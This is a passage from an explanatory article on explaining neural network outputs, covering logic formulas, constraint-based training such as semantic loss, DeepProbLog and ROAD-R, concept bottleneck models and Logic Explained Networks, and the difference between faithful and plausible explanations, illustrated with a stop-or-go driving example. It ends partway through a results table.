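# Explaining neural network outputs with logical constraints and with natural-language explanations

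## What it means to explain a network's output

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another and learns its behaviour from examples, rather than following instructions that somebody wrote. An explanation of its output is a statement offered as the reason the network gave that output. Researchers have developed two broad kinds of explanation: logical formulas over named properties, such as "red light", and reasons that a model writes in ordinary language. With both kinds, somebody has to work out whether the stated reason is the real one, because the network produces only an answer.

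### What a network computes

A basic neural network consists of layers of small processing units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, 2023). The last layer produces the prediction. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations of the company's language models as long lists of numbers, between the input words and the output words, that are hard to decode.

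A training program sets a network's weights by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples, shifting every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this many times. Nobody decides what a given weight should stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

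A person who has all of a network's weights has a complete description of the computation but still cannot tell why the network gave its answer. One reason is that single units rarely have single meanings. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as a proposed explanation of why one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The number of possible inputs is another obstacle, since even a single unit with n on-off inputs can face 2ⁿ different input patterns, or more than a million for 20 inputs. Watching the outputs does not reveal how the network computes them either. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one using features that hold up anywhere and the other using a brittle shortcut.

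### A car that stops, and the logic to describe it

A small example will serve for everything logical that follows. It comes from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, who simplified it from a public collection of driving footage. A network receives an image from a dashboard camera and outputs "stop" or "go", under the rule that a pedestrian or a red light requires stopping. The network first computes three concepts, meaning named, human-readable properties with a value between 0 and 1. For one image it might give 0.9 to "red light", 0.2 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to "green light". A logical component then applies the rule to these values and arrives at "stop". A system of this build, with a network that recognises concepts and a logical part that reasons from them, is a neuro-symbolic model. (Training can attach the wrong meaning to a concept's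 name, a problem large enough to need separate treatment.)

Many driving networks have no such middle stage. The network in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) maps video frames directly to acceleration and change of course, and nothing inside it is labeled.

The rule needs only a few symbols.

| Symbol | Read as | Example | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
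| ¬ | not | ¬pedestrian | there is no pedestrian |
| ∧ | and | pedestrian ∧ red light | both are present |
| ∨ | or | pedestrian ∨ red light | at least one is present, possibly both |
| → | implies | red light → stop | always, except when the light is red and the output is "go" |
| ↔ | exactly when | red light ↔ stop | both sides are true or both are false |
| ∀x | for all x | ∀x (RedLight(x) → Stop(x)) | every image x with a red light gets "stop" |

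People often misread "implies". A car that never moves satisfies (pedestrian ∨ red light) → stop, because the formula requires nothing when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. Marconato and colleagues therefore use the two-way version, (pedestrian ∨ red light) ↔ stop, which also requires the car to go in that case.

A logical formula that begins with "for all" (∀) applies to every image the network labels. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example of a network that labels pictures of animals. The formula ∀x (Shark(x) → Fish(x)) means that the network must also label as a fish anything it labels as a shark, and ∀x (Shark(x) → ¬Trout(x)) means that it must not label the same animal as both a shark and a trout. Much of the literature the paper surveys writes its formulas as rules of this form. The left side has one or more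 literals joined by "and", where a literal is a basic statement or its negation, and the right side has a single output or its negation.

One more form matters, the "or" of "and"s. Take the four combinations of pedestrian and red light. Three of them require stopping, and listing those three gives

(pedestrian ∧ red light) ∨ (pedestrian ∧ ¬red light) ∨ (¬pedestrian ∧ red light),

which shrinks to pedestrian ∨ red light. Any formula over true-or-false concepts can take this form, because one can always list the combinations that make it true. The attraction for explanation is that each "and" describes one situation that is enough by itself. Suppose an emergency vehicle may pass a red light when nobody is crossing. The condition for stopping becomes pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬emergency), and a reader can take in the two situations one at a time. The drawback is length: every added concept doubles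 the number of combinations, and the list does not always shrink as nicely as it does here.

The same formula can serve as a logical constraint, which people require or encourage the network to satisfy, or as a logic explanation, which describes when the network actually predicts a class.

### Three reasons for one "stop"

Take an image with a red light and an empty crossing, for which the network outputs "stop". Somebody asks why. Here are three possible replies:

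- a formula: red light → stop, together with the fact that "red light" is true here;
- a set of pixels: the patch of the image that contains the traffic light;
- a sentence: "The car stops because the light is red."

These three explanations amount to different claims. The formula covers every image in which the concept is true, so a red light at which the network outputs "go" would refute it. The patch of pixels is a claim about where the decisive information was, and it would fit a network that responds to the colour of the lamp or one that responds to the shape of the box around it. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that score the parts of an input by importance. These methods indicate which parts matter but not how the network uses them. Different scoring methods can also give substantially different results for the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the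 parameters of the model they are meant to explain.

The sentence is the easiest of the three to understand, but the hardest to relate to what the network computed. A program generated the words, and a fluent sentence about a red light may or may not be connected to the arithmetic that produced "stop".

One way to probe any of the three is with a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that shows whether and why the output changes. If repainting the red light green and leaving everything else alone flips the output to "go", the light made a difference. This is good evidence, but the test can miss a feature that was enough for the output on its own. If there is also a pedestrian on the crossing, repainting the light changes nothing, even though the red light alone was enough for "stop". A method that identifies what was enough for an output may therefore not identify what would have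 changed it, and vice versa.

### One output or all of them, the model or the answer

A local explanation covers one output, such as why the network output "stop" for a particular image. A global explanation covers a whole class of outputs or the entire network, such as when the network outputs "stop" at all. The two research traditions differ sharply in which kind they produce. Of the 81 distinct rule-extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues catalogued, 78 are global. Of the 50 papers in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), 46 give local explanations, partly because the survey was meant to cover explanations of predictions.

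Explanations also differ in when they arise. The neuro-symbolic car's explanation is built in, because the output has to pass through the concepts and the rule. With other networks, researchers add a post hoc explanation after training, for example by fitting a small decision tree to the network's answers. There is often a good case that built-in explanations are safer, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers still have to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input counts in many networks. Researchers had treated attention as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. When the explanation is text, the model can write it before, after or along with the answer.

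Explaining a model also differs from justifying its answer. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference in *Generating Visual Explanations* with a photograph of a water bird. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" describes how the network reached its answer, while "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" describes why the answer fits the picture. They chose to generate the second kind because people who know nothing about computer vision can use it. But such a sentence can be true of the bird and unrelated to how the network classified it.

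Kim and colleagues tried to connect explanations more closely to the model. They asked people to watch 77 hours of dashcam video, imagine themselves as driving instructors, and write down what the driver was doing and why. They then trained a text generator on these sentences and tied its attention to the image regions that the driving network attended to. This generally made the generated sentences match the human ones better. But as they acknowledge, the human sentences are mostly an onlooker's rationalisations, and nobody can collect the driving network's own reasons for comparison. A better match with the human sentences is therefore weak evidence about what caused the network's output.

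Logical explanations are older than natural-language ones. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a trained network to 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s, then the field declined, perhaps along with interest in neural networks generally, and it has revived in recent years. A typical rule was IF (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₅) THEN o₁, with inputs on the left and a class on the right. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe two systems that started from rules instead. KBANN, from 1989, built a network out of hand-written rules, and KBCNN, from 1993, could also turn the network back into rules. Written justifications for deep networks arrived around 2016 as an offshoot of image captioning. Hendricks and colleagues used a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and rewarded their generator for sentences from which a second network could guess the species. Mentioning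 the red eye earned a reward because it distinguishes a grebe from an albatross, whether or not the classifier had used the eye. Language models have since taken over most of this work, and the same model can produce both the answer and the explanation.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers kept conflating separate qualities of a good explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the network to its output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable the explanation seems to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that plausibility can be high even when the explanation is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong. Utility is how much the explanation helps somebody do a task, such as catching the model's errors. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models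 with Varied Explanations*, still treats the three as complementary and evaluates them separately.

A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a driving network was trained on footage in which other cars nearly always brake at red lights, and it learned to output "stop" whenever brake lights are lit ahead. It now stops behind a van at a red light. Three programs each give the safety driver an explanation.

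One explanation is "The light is red." This is plausible, but it misdescribes how the network decides. It is worse than no explanation, because the driver will relax at the next red light on an empty road, where the network will output "go".

Another prints every weight and activation in the calculation, from image to output. This is completely faithful, but no driver can read it, let alone act on it before the junction.

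The last program highlights a random patch of the image, in the sky if the frame is sharp and on the tarmac if it is blurred. Nobody finds the patch convincing, and it had no effect on the output. But this network makes most of its mistakes on blurred frames, so a driver who notices the pattern will take the wheel at the right moments. Jacovi and Goldberg devised the original version for text, which highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

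They argue that people's ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasons a human would give fails too, because a network may reach its output differently, especially when it is wrong. If users perform better with an explanation, that shows only that it is useful. Confusing these qualities with faithfulness can do real damage, as in their example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

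A logic explanation is a formula that gives answers of its own, so one can measure how often they agree with the network's. The share that agree is the formula's fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that fidelity can stand in for faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The brake-light network violates that assumption. On footage where a car is always braking ahead at red lights and nobody brakes anywhere else, the formula red light ↔ stop agrees with the network on every frame but is wrong about why the network stops.

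An explanation short enough to read probably can't be perfectly faithful. It simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs the loss will be noticeable. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness by degree instead, either by model and task or by region of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for images of empty crossings but not for crowded ones, and it could still be quite useful to someone who knew this.

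## Training a network to obey logical rules

Suppose a driving network gives "red light" the value 0.8 and "stop" the value 0.3 for the same image. With a cut-off of 0.5, the red light counts as present and the car drives on. Ordinary training does not rule this out, because it compares each output only with its own label. A logical constraint adds a relation between the outputs, in this case red light → stop.

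Giunchiglia and colleagues define learning with logical constraints as a problem with three parts (C, X, Π). C lists the input features and the outputs, and the values each can take. X is a finite set of examples with their correct answers, and both may be incomplete. Π is a finite, non-empty set of logical formulas that limit which outputs can go with each input. Ordinary supervised learning already needs C and X, so only Π is new. Their survey groups methods by whether they are meant to improve accuracy, learn from less data, or guarantee that the outputs satisfy the formulas. Some researchers also count explanation as a benefit of these methods, but it is not one of the aims in the survey's grouping.

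We can show how the main methods differ using only the values 0.8 and 0.3. The network produces both values itself, whereas in the earlier car example a logical component inferred "stop" from the concepts.

### A penalty for breaking the rule

Treat the two values as probabilities of independent events. There are four possible combinations, and the rule forbids one of them.

| Red light | Stop | Probability | Rule |
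|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | holds |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | broken |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | holds |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | holds |

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.44. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn this probability into a penalty by taking minus its logarithm, here −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82. For a rule α and outputs with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

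−log Σ (over every x that satisfies α) Π (xᵢ true) pᵢ × Π (xᵢ false) (1 − pᵢ),

where each x is one combination of true and false outputs. The training program multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the usual error.

In the example, raising "stop" shrinks the penalty, and so does lowering "red light". The slopes are about −1.8 and +1.6, so training pushes on both numbers at once. (A network can end up satisfying the rule vacuously, by no longer reporting red lights.)

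Xu and colleagues derived the penalty formula from a list of axioms and proved that, apart from scaling, no other function satisfies them all. One axiom is that a stricter rule never has a smaller penalty, so logically equivalent rules always have the same penalty.

They tested the penalty on tasks where valid outputs are rare. In one, a network received a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing and had to mark the shortest path between two points. On the test grids, the penalty raised the share of answers that formed any path between the points from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.62% to 28.51%. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.91% to 83.14%. In another task, a network predicted how people rank four types of sushi, and the penalty raised the share of valid rankings from 2.72% to 55.28%.

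Simple rules help less. One such rule is that every picture of a handwritten digit shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, a penalty for breaking this rule raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%, because it pushed the network's predictions towards a single digit even where there was no label. However, a standard penalty on uncertain predictions, which uses no logical rule, reached 96.27%. When all the pictures had labels, the rule made no significant difference, since a network that fits its labels already satisfies it.

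Semantic loss does not explain a network's outputs. Its penalty applies only during training. The trained network has the same layers as one trained without the penalty, and nothing in a prediction shows whether the rule influenced it.

### Rules that can be partly true

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and logical symbols with arithmetic. "Not a" is usually 1 − a. "And" and "or" have several versions, and the software library *LTNtorch* (2024) offers the three most common.

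| Version | a ∧ b | a ∨ b | Red light → stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.5 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.44 |

The last column treats red light → stop as ¬red light ∨ stop, so it combines 0.2 with 0.3. The product version matches the earlier probability, but only because each concept occurs once in the rule. The statement "there is a red light or there is no red light" is certain, but its product truth is 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84.

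The way someone writes a fuzzy rule can change its effect on training. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare semantic loss with a fuzzy version of the one-digit rule. One way of writing the rule had a truth value of exactly 1 whatever the network's output. Another stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not make it useful for training.

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, base a learning system on fuzzy truth. A predicate such as RedLight is a network that returns a degree of truth for each image. Labels are also written as formulas, so RedLight(image 12) means that image 12 contains a red light. Training adjusts the weights to make all the formulas together as true as possible. *NeuPSL* (2022) notes that this relaxes the rules into a loss function, so the method is another kind of penalty.

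"For all" needs arithmetic too. Badreddine and colleagues combine the truth values u₁, …, uₙ of a rule on n images into

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p).

Suppose the rule has truth 0.44 on one image and 1 on two others. With p = 1, the result is the plain average, 0.81. With p = 2 it is 0.68, and with p = 10 it is 0.50, so a larger p gives the worst case more weight. The choice of "or" also affects learning. In the Gödel version, only the larger of 0.2 and 0.3 affects the result, so training adjusts "stop" but not "red light". Badreddine and colleagues recommend the product version, with small corrections at the extremes where the slopes vanish or explode.

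The method is still in use. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies it to processes such as loan applications. After training, a user can check how true a formula is on a set of images, and might find that "every red light gets a stop" has truth 0.95. This value measures the network's behaviour on those images, but doesn't show how the network arrived at any one output.

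### A logic program that does the reasoning

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses the rule to compute the prediction rather than as a penalty. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities and rules derive consequences from them, by letting a neural network supply the probability of a fact. The network no longer outputs a separate value of 0.3 for "stop", because the program computes the probability of "stop" from the facts and rules.

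Say the rules are that a red light requires stopping and that a pedestrian requires stopping, and the network gives "red light" 0.8 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The system answers the query "stop?" in four steps:

1. It collects the rules that bear on this query for this image, and runs the network to get the probabilities of the concepts in them.
2. It rewrites those rules as one formula, stop ↔ red light ∨ pedestrian.
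3. It compiles the formula into a diagram whose "or" branches cannot both be true, here red light ∨ (¬red light ∧ pedestrian).
4. It multiplies at each "and" and adds at each "or", which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

The program can explain its answer by returning the rules it used, the formula and the value of each concept, so anyone can redo the calculation. It also computes how much the answer would change with each concept's value. The slope is 0.8 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", so this "stop" depends mostly on the light. The explanation is faithful for the reasoning step, since "stop" is computed from these numbers alone. But it doesn't show why the network gave "red light" 0.8, and Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logical and neural sides are black boxes to each other.

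The slopes also make it possible to train the network from final answers alone. In the main experiment, the system saw pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum, and the program contained the rule for addition. The network learned to recognise single digits without ever receiving a label for one, and the whole system beat an ordinary image network that had to learn the sums directly. After training on single-digit sums, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network could not do at all. (Correct sums do not guarantee that a network has attached the right meanings to its concepts.)

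In a sorting task, the program contained a sorting procedure and the network had to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy, while a rival system with a similar design reached 20.65%. All these experiments measured accuracy or speed, not whether the formulas helped anyone understand an answer.

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog can also express relations between objects because it works in first-order logic.

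### Output layers that cannot break the rule

The simplest way to guarantee that a network obeys a rule is to add one operation at its end. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) does this for rules in which one class belongs to another, such as stomach → gastrointestinal system. Its coherent hierarchical network replaces the value of the broader class with the larger of the two values. In the car example, where "red light" has a value of 0.8, the layer raises "stop" from 0.3 to max(0.3, 0.8) = 0.8, so "stop" passes any cut-off that "red light" passes.

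Lowering "red light" to 0.3 would have satisfied the rule equally well, and some earlier systems made corrections in that direction. The rule can establish that the two numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

Adding the layer without changing the training can distort the concepts the network learns. For example, an image might show a pedestrian but no red light, and the network might give "red light" 0.3 and "stop" 0.1. The layer then outputs 0.3 for "stop", taken from "red light". Because the correct output is "stop", ordinary training tries to raise that 0.3, and with these values the net effect is to raise "red light" for an image that has none. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss so that "red light" can contribute to "stop" during training only when a red light is present. In this example, training then lowers "red light" and raises "stop". In their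 experiments, the network outperformed the best existing methods on 20 standard datasets.

Their next model, the coherent-by-construction network, accepts rules with several conditions, including negative ones. For example, a rule can require that a medical image showing the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, show the lower part. The layer finds the smallest set of extra classes that makes the prediction obey every rule, in time proportional to the number of rules. This speed requires that no class depend, directly or through other rules, on its own absence. MultiPlexNet, another successor in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues, also allows linear arithmetic in constraints. It writes the constraint as an "or" of "and"s and gives the output layer a separate transformation for each "and".

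A layer like this explains an output only when it changes that output. In the example, the layer raised "stop" to 0.8 to match the value of "red light", as the rule requires. Comparing the values before and after the layer confirms this. If the network had given "stop" 0.9 by itself, the output would still obey the rule, but the rule would not explain it because the layer would have changed nothing.

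### Six driving models and 243 rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measures how often networks break such rules when they haven't been trained to obey them. It adds 243 rules to a collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. People had drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights in each frame, and given each box some of 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where. Most of the rules (214) forbid two labels from applying to the same box, such as red and green for a traffic light. Others have the form "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

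The researchers trained six leading video models on the labels alone. At every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the figure reached 99%. All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green. Many of the other violations may simply be missing labels. Two of the rules require every box to have an agent and nearly every agent to have a location, so a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, and most predictions broke roughly two. The more accurate models did not follow the rules better.

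Adding a fuzzy penalty during training improved accuracy a little in most cases. With the Łukasiewicz version, the best of the six models rose from 30.78 to 31.78 on a detection score out of 100, while another fell from 28.79 to 28.47. These figures use the best of three penalty weights for each model, which probably overstates the benefit slightly. Surprisingly, the penalty never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke the rules. Semantic loss, by contrast, made valid paths ten times as common on the small grids, so the effect of a penalty on compliance seems to depend heavily on the task and the method.

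Correcting the outputs afterwards did guarantee that they obeyed the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues passed each prediction to a solver, a program that searches for the set of label changes with the lowest total weight that satisfies every rule. When every change had the same weight, accuracy fell for all six models. When changes had more weight for labels the model predicted more accurately, accuracy never fell, though it rose by less than 0.2 points at the standard setting. The best system combined the penalty with the corrections and scored 31.81, about one point above the same model without rules.

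Rules are worth more when labels are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained one of these models on different shares of the labelled footage, with these detection scores:

| Penalty | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
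| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The largest gain, almost four points, came when the model was trained with a fifth of the labels. With all the labels, the Gödel penalty lowered the score. The product version, which Badreddine and colleagues recommend, hardly helped. Each score comes from the training round that scored best on the evaluation footage itself, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

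### Writing the rules and computing with them

This approach requires people to write the rules. For ROAD-R, the researchers drafted a list, removed every rule that followed from the others, and kept only those that held for every label in the dataset. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians often cross elsewhere. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some mistaken human labels violated it. They judged the effort negligible compared with labelling the videos, and the rules can help to catch labelling errors. But road scenes have familiar categories and rules that anyone can state. The approach offers much less where nobody knows the rules in advance or where the relevant concepts have no names.

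Training with logical rules can also require a lot of computation. Semantic loss sums over every combination of outputs that the rule allows, and the ROAD-R rules allow 4,985,868 of them. Xu and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by compiling the rule into a circuit, in which each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some rules exact compilation is hard in theory, and the circuit may be too large to use. DeepProbLog needs a similar compilation step. Its training time on the sorting task grew from 11 seconds with lists of two numbers to 245 seconds with lists of six. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) is a recent attempt to speed up this kind of inference and covers DeepProbLog programs.

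Worst-case complexity can also overstate how hard a problem is in practice. Finding the smallest correction to a ROAD-R prediction is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, yet the solver took at most about a millisecond. Fuzzy penalties avoid the exact sum but can use a lot of memory. Stoian and colleagues estimated that the standard implementation would need more than 100 GiB on the driving data. They reduced this to less than 25 GiB by taking advantage of how few labels most rules mention.

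### Whether obeying a rule explains an output

Several papers treat a network's compliance with logical rules as a form of explanation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* that training with constraints "enhances the interpretability" of a network by regulating its behaviour. Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024) write in *Semantic Objective Functions* that constraints can make a network more interpretable because they embed human expert knowledge in it.

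If an output layer guarantees the rule "red light → stop", a safety engineer knows that every output will obey it and can rely on that without understanding the network. This is more than most explanations offer. But the guarantee only rules out certain outputs, and people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the system produced a particular one.

The car that never moves and the brake-light network, both described earlier, can obey the rule red light → stop even though the red light is not why they stop. Even when a model obeys every rule, the rules may permit many different outputs. The 243 ROAD-R rules exclude more than 99.9% of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels, but almost five million remain, and the rules cannot explain why the model outputs one of these rather than another.

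Mendez-Lucero and colleagues see part of this problem and distinguish satisfying a constraint from learning it. Take the rule that exactly one of two statements is true. A network that always picks the same statement satisfies the rule and has a semantic loss of zero. Their loss rewards spreading probability evenly over everything the rule allows. In their tests, training with it came very close to an even split from every starting point, while training with semantic loss often ended far from one. An even spread represents the rule better, but it doesn't explain a particular output any better, and for a given image usually only one of the allowed answers is right.

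Li and colleagues get closer to an explanation by tracking how a network satisfies each rule. Their training method gives every part of a rule an adjustable weight. For red light → stop, the weights would indicate whether the rule holds on an image because "stop" is true or merely because "red light" is false. This helps reveal what a penalty has done to a network, but it describes only the outputs, not the computation that produced them.

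A rule can help explain an output only if it takes part in producing it. In DeepProbLog the rule always does, and in a hard output layer it does when the layer changes a value. With a semantic or fuzzy penalty, the rule has no role after training. The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues lists using constraints to explain predictions as an open challenge that only a few papers had begun to explore, which seems fairer than claiming that adding rules automatically makes a network interpretable.

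## Reading logical formulas out of a trained network

Logical rules can also be extracted from a trained network. People choose the concepts, the network learns how to combine them, and a program then translates what the network learned into a formula. Because nobody imposed this formula, it can be surprising. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) gives the example snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf, which would alert a reader that the training photographs of wolves were biased.

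The rule extraction methods of the 1990s produced formulas over a network's inputs. For a photograph the inputs are pixels, and a rule about single pixels doesn't help anyone understand the network. Newer methods therefore usually start from a network with a layer of named concepts.

### Concepts first, output second

A concept bottleneck model is built like the neuro-symbolic car, except that it also learns the second stage. It computes f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept values and f computes the output from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one from an ordinary network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in later ones.

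They compared three ways of training the two stages. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits f to the values that g produces, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the output error plus λ times the concept error. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to name the species in the bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues also used, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

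| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the x-rays and between two and seven percentage points on the birds.

A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is an artefact can correct the value of that concept and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. Changing a concept also gives a counterfactual, such as "without the bone spur, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". This describes how the model's prediction would change, not what would happen to the patient if the spur were gone.

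A bottleneck does not show how the model combines the concepts. In the x-ray model, f was a small neural network with three layers, so a reader could see its ten inputs but not the rule it applied to them.

### From weights to a formula

Ciravegna and colleagues call a network a Logic Explained Network if its inputs are concepts with values between 0 and 1 and if its training keeps it simple enough for a program to extract a formula for each output. The concepts can come from a table of data, an image network, or another Logic Explained Network. The network can also learn to imitate an existing classifier, in which case the formulas describe the imitating network rather than the original classifier.

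An early version, the ψ network, kept its formulas short by deleting most of its connections, which reduced its accuracy. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the deletions with a first layer that weights the concepts relative to one another. For example, a car might output "stop" or "go" from three concepts: "red light", "pedestrian" and "rain".

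1. **Score the concepts.** For each concept j, the layer adds up the absolute values of the weights leading out of it. Call the sum γⱼ, and suppose it is 2.0 for "red light", 1.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "rain".
2. **Turn the scores into shares.** The share of concept j is αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(γₗ/τ), where the sum runs over all the concepts and τ is a temperature that the user sets. With τ = 1 the shares are about 0.50, 0.41 and 0.08.
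3. **Rescale the inputs.** Dividing by the largest share gives 1, 0.82 and 0.17. The layer multiplies each concept's value by this number, so the rest of the network receives "rain" at about a sixth of its strength.
4. **Penalise spreading.** Training adds λ times the entropy, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, to the usual error. The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share and about 1.10 if all three count equally. Here it is 0.92.
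5. **Mask.** After training, only concepts with a rescaled share of at least 0.5 can enter the formula. "Rain" drops out.
6. **Build a truth table.** The program runs the network on a set of images, rounds the remaining concepts and the output to 0 or 1, and lists the results.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Network's output | Formula for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stop | red light ∧ ¬pedestrian |
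| 1 | 1 | stop | red light ∧ pedestrian |
| 0 | 1 | stop | ¬red light ∧ pedestrian |
| 0 | 0 | go | none |

Each "stop" row is a local explanation of the images that fall into it. Joining the rows with "or" gives a global explanation. The standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm then merges rows that differ in a single concept. The top two rows merge into "red light" and the middle two into "pedestrian", which leaves red light ∨ pedestrian.

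The entropy penalty can make a large difference to which features the network keeps. Barbiero and colleagues built a toy problem with four on-off features, where one of the outputs depended on only two of them. The network discarded an irrelevant feature under the entropy penalty, but that feature kept a rescaled share of about 0.99 under a more common penalty on the total size of the weights.

The formula can differ from the network in several ways. The formula omits "rain", but the network still receives a weakened version of it. Rounding treats "red light" values of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same, though the network may respond to them differently. The table has only the combinations that occur in the data. The program adds rows in order of how many examples they cover, and stops when another row doesn't make the formula more accurate on validation data. If pedestrians rarely cross on green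 in the footage, the program could leave out the row for that case, which is the one a safety engineer cares about.

The temperature τ also affects which concepts pass the mask. A concept passes only if its score is within τ × ln 2 of the highest score. At τ = 1 that margin is 0.69, but at τ = 0.2 it is 0.14, and the same weights would give the formula "red light" alone. In practice the weights adapt to the temperature during training. On one dataset, Barbiero and colleagues varied τ from 4 to 6 and λ by a factor of a thousand, and the formulas' accuracy stayed between about 86% and 90%.

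### Four tests

Barbiero and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks: predicting from hospital records whether intensive-care patients would recover (the MIMIC-II dataset), telling electoral democracies from other regimes using political indices for 202 countries since 1789 (V-Dem), deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even (MNIST), and identifying a bird's species from an image (CUB). They trained each model five times on different parts of the data. All figures in the table are percentages except the last column, which counts the terms in a formula.

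| Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Fidelity | Consistency | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.1 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 28.8 | 3.5 |
| V-Dem | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 46.3 | 3.1 |
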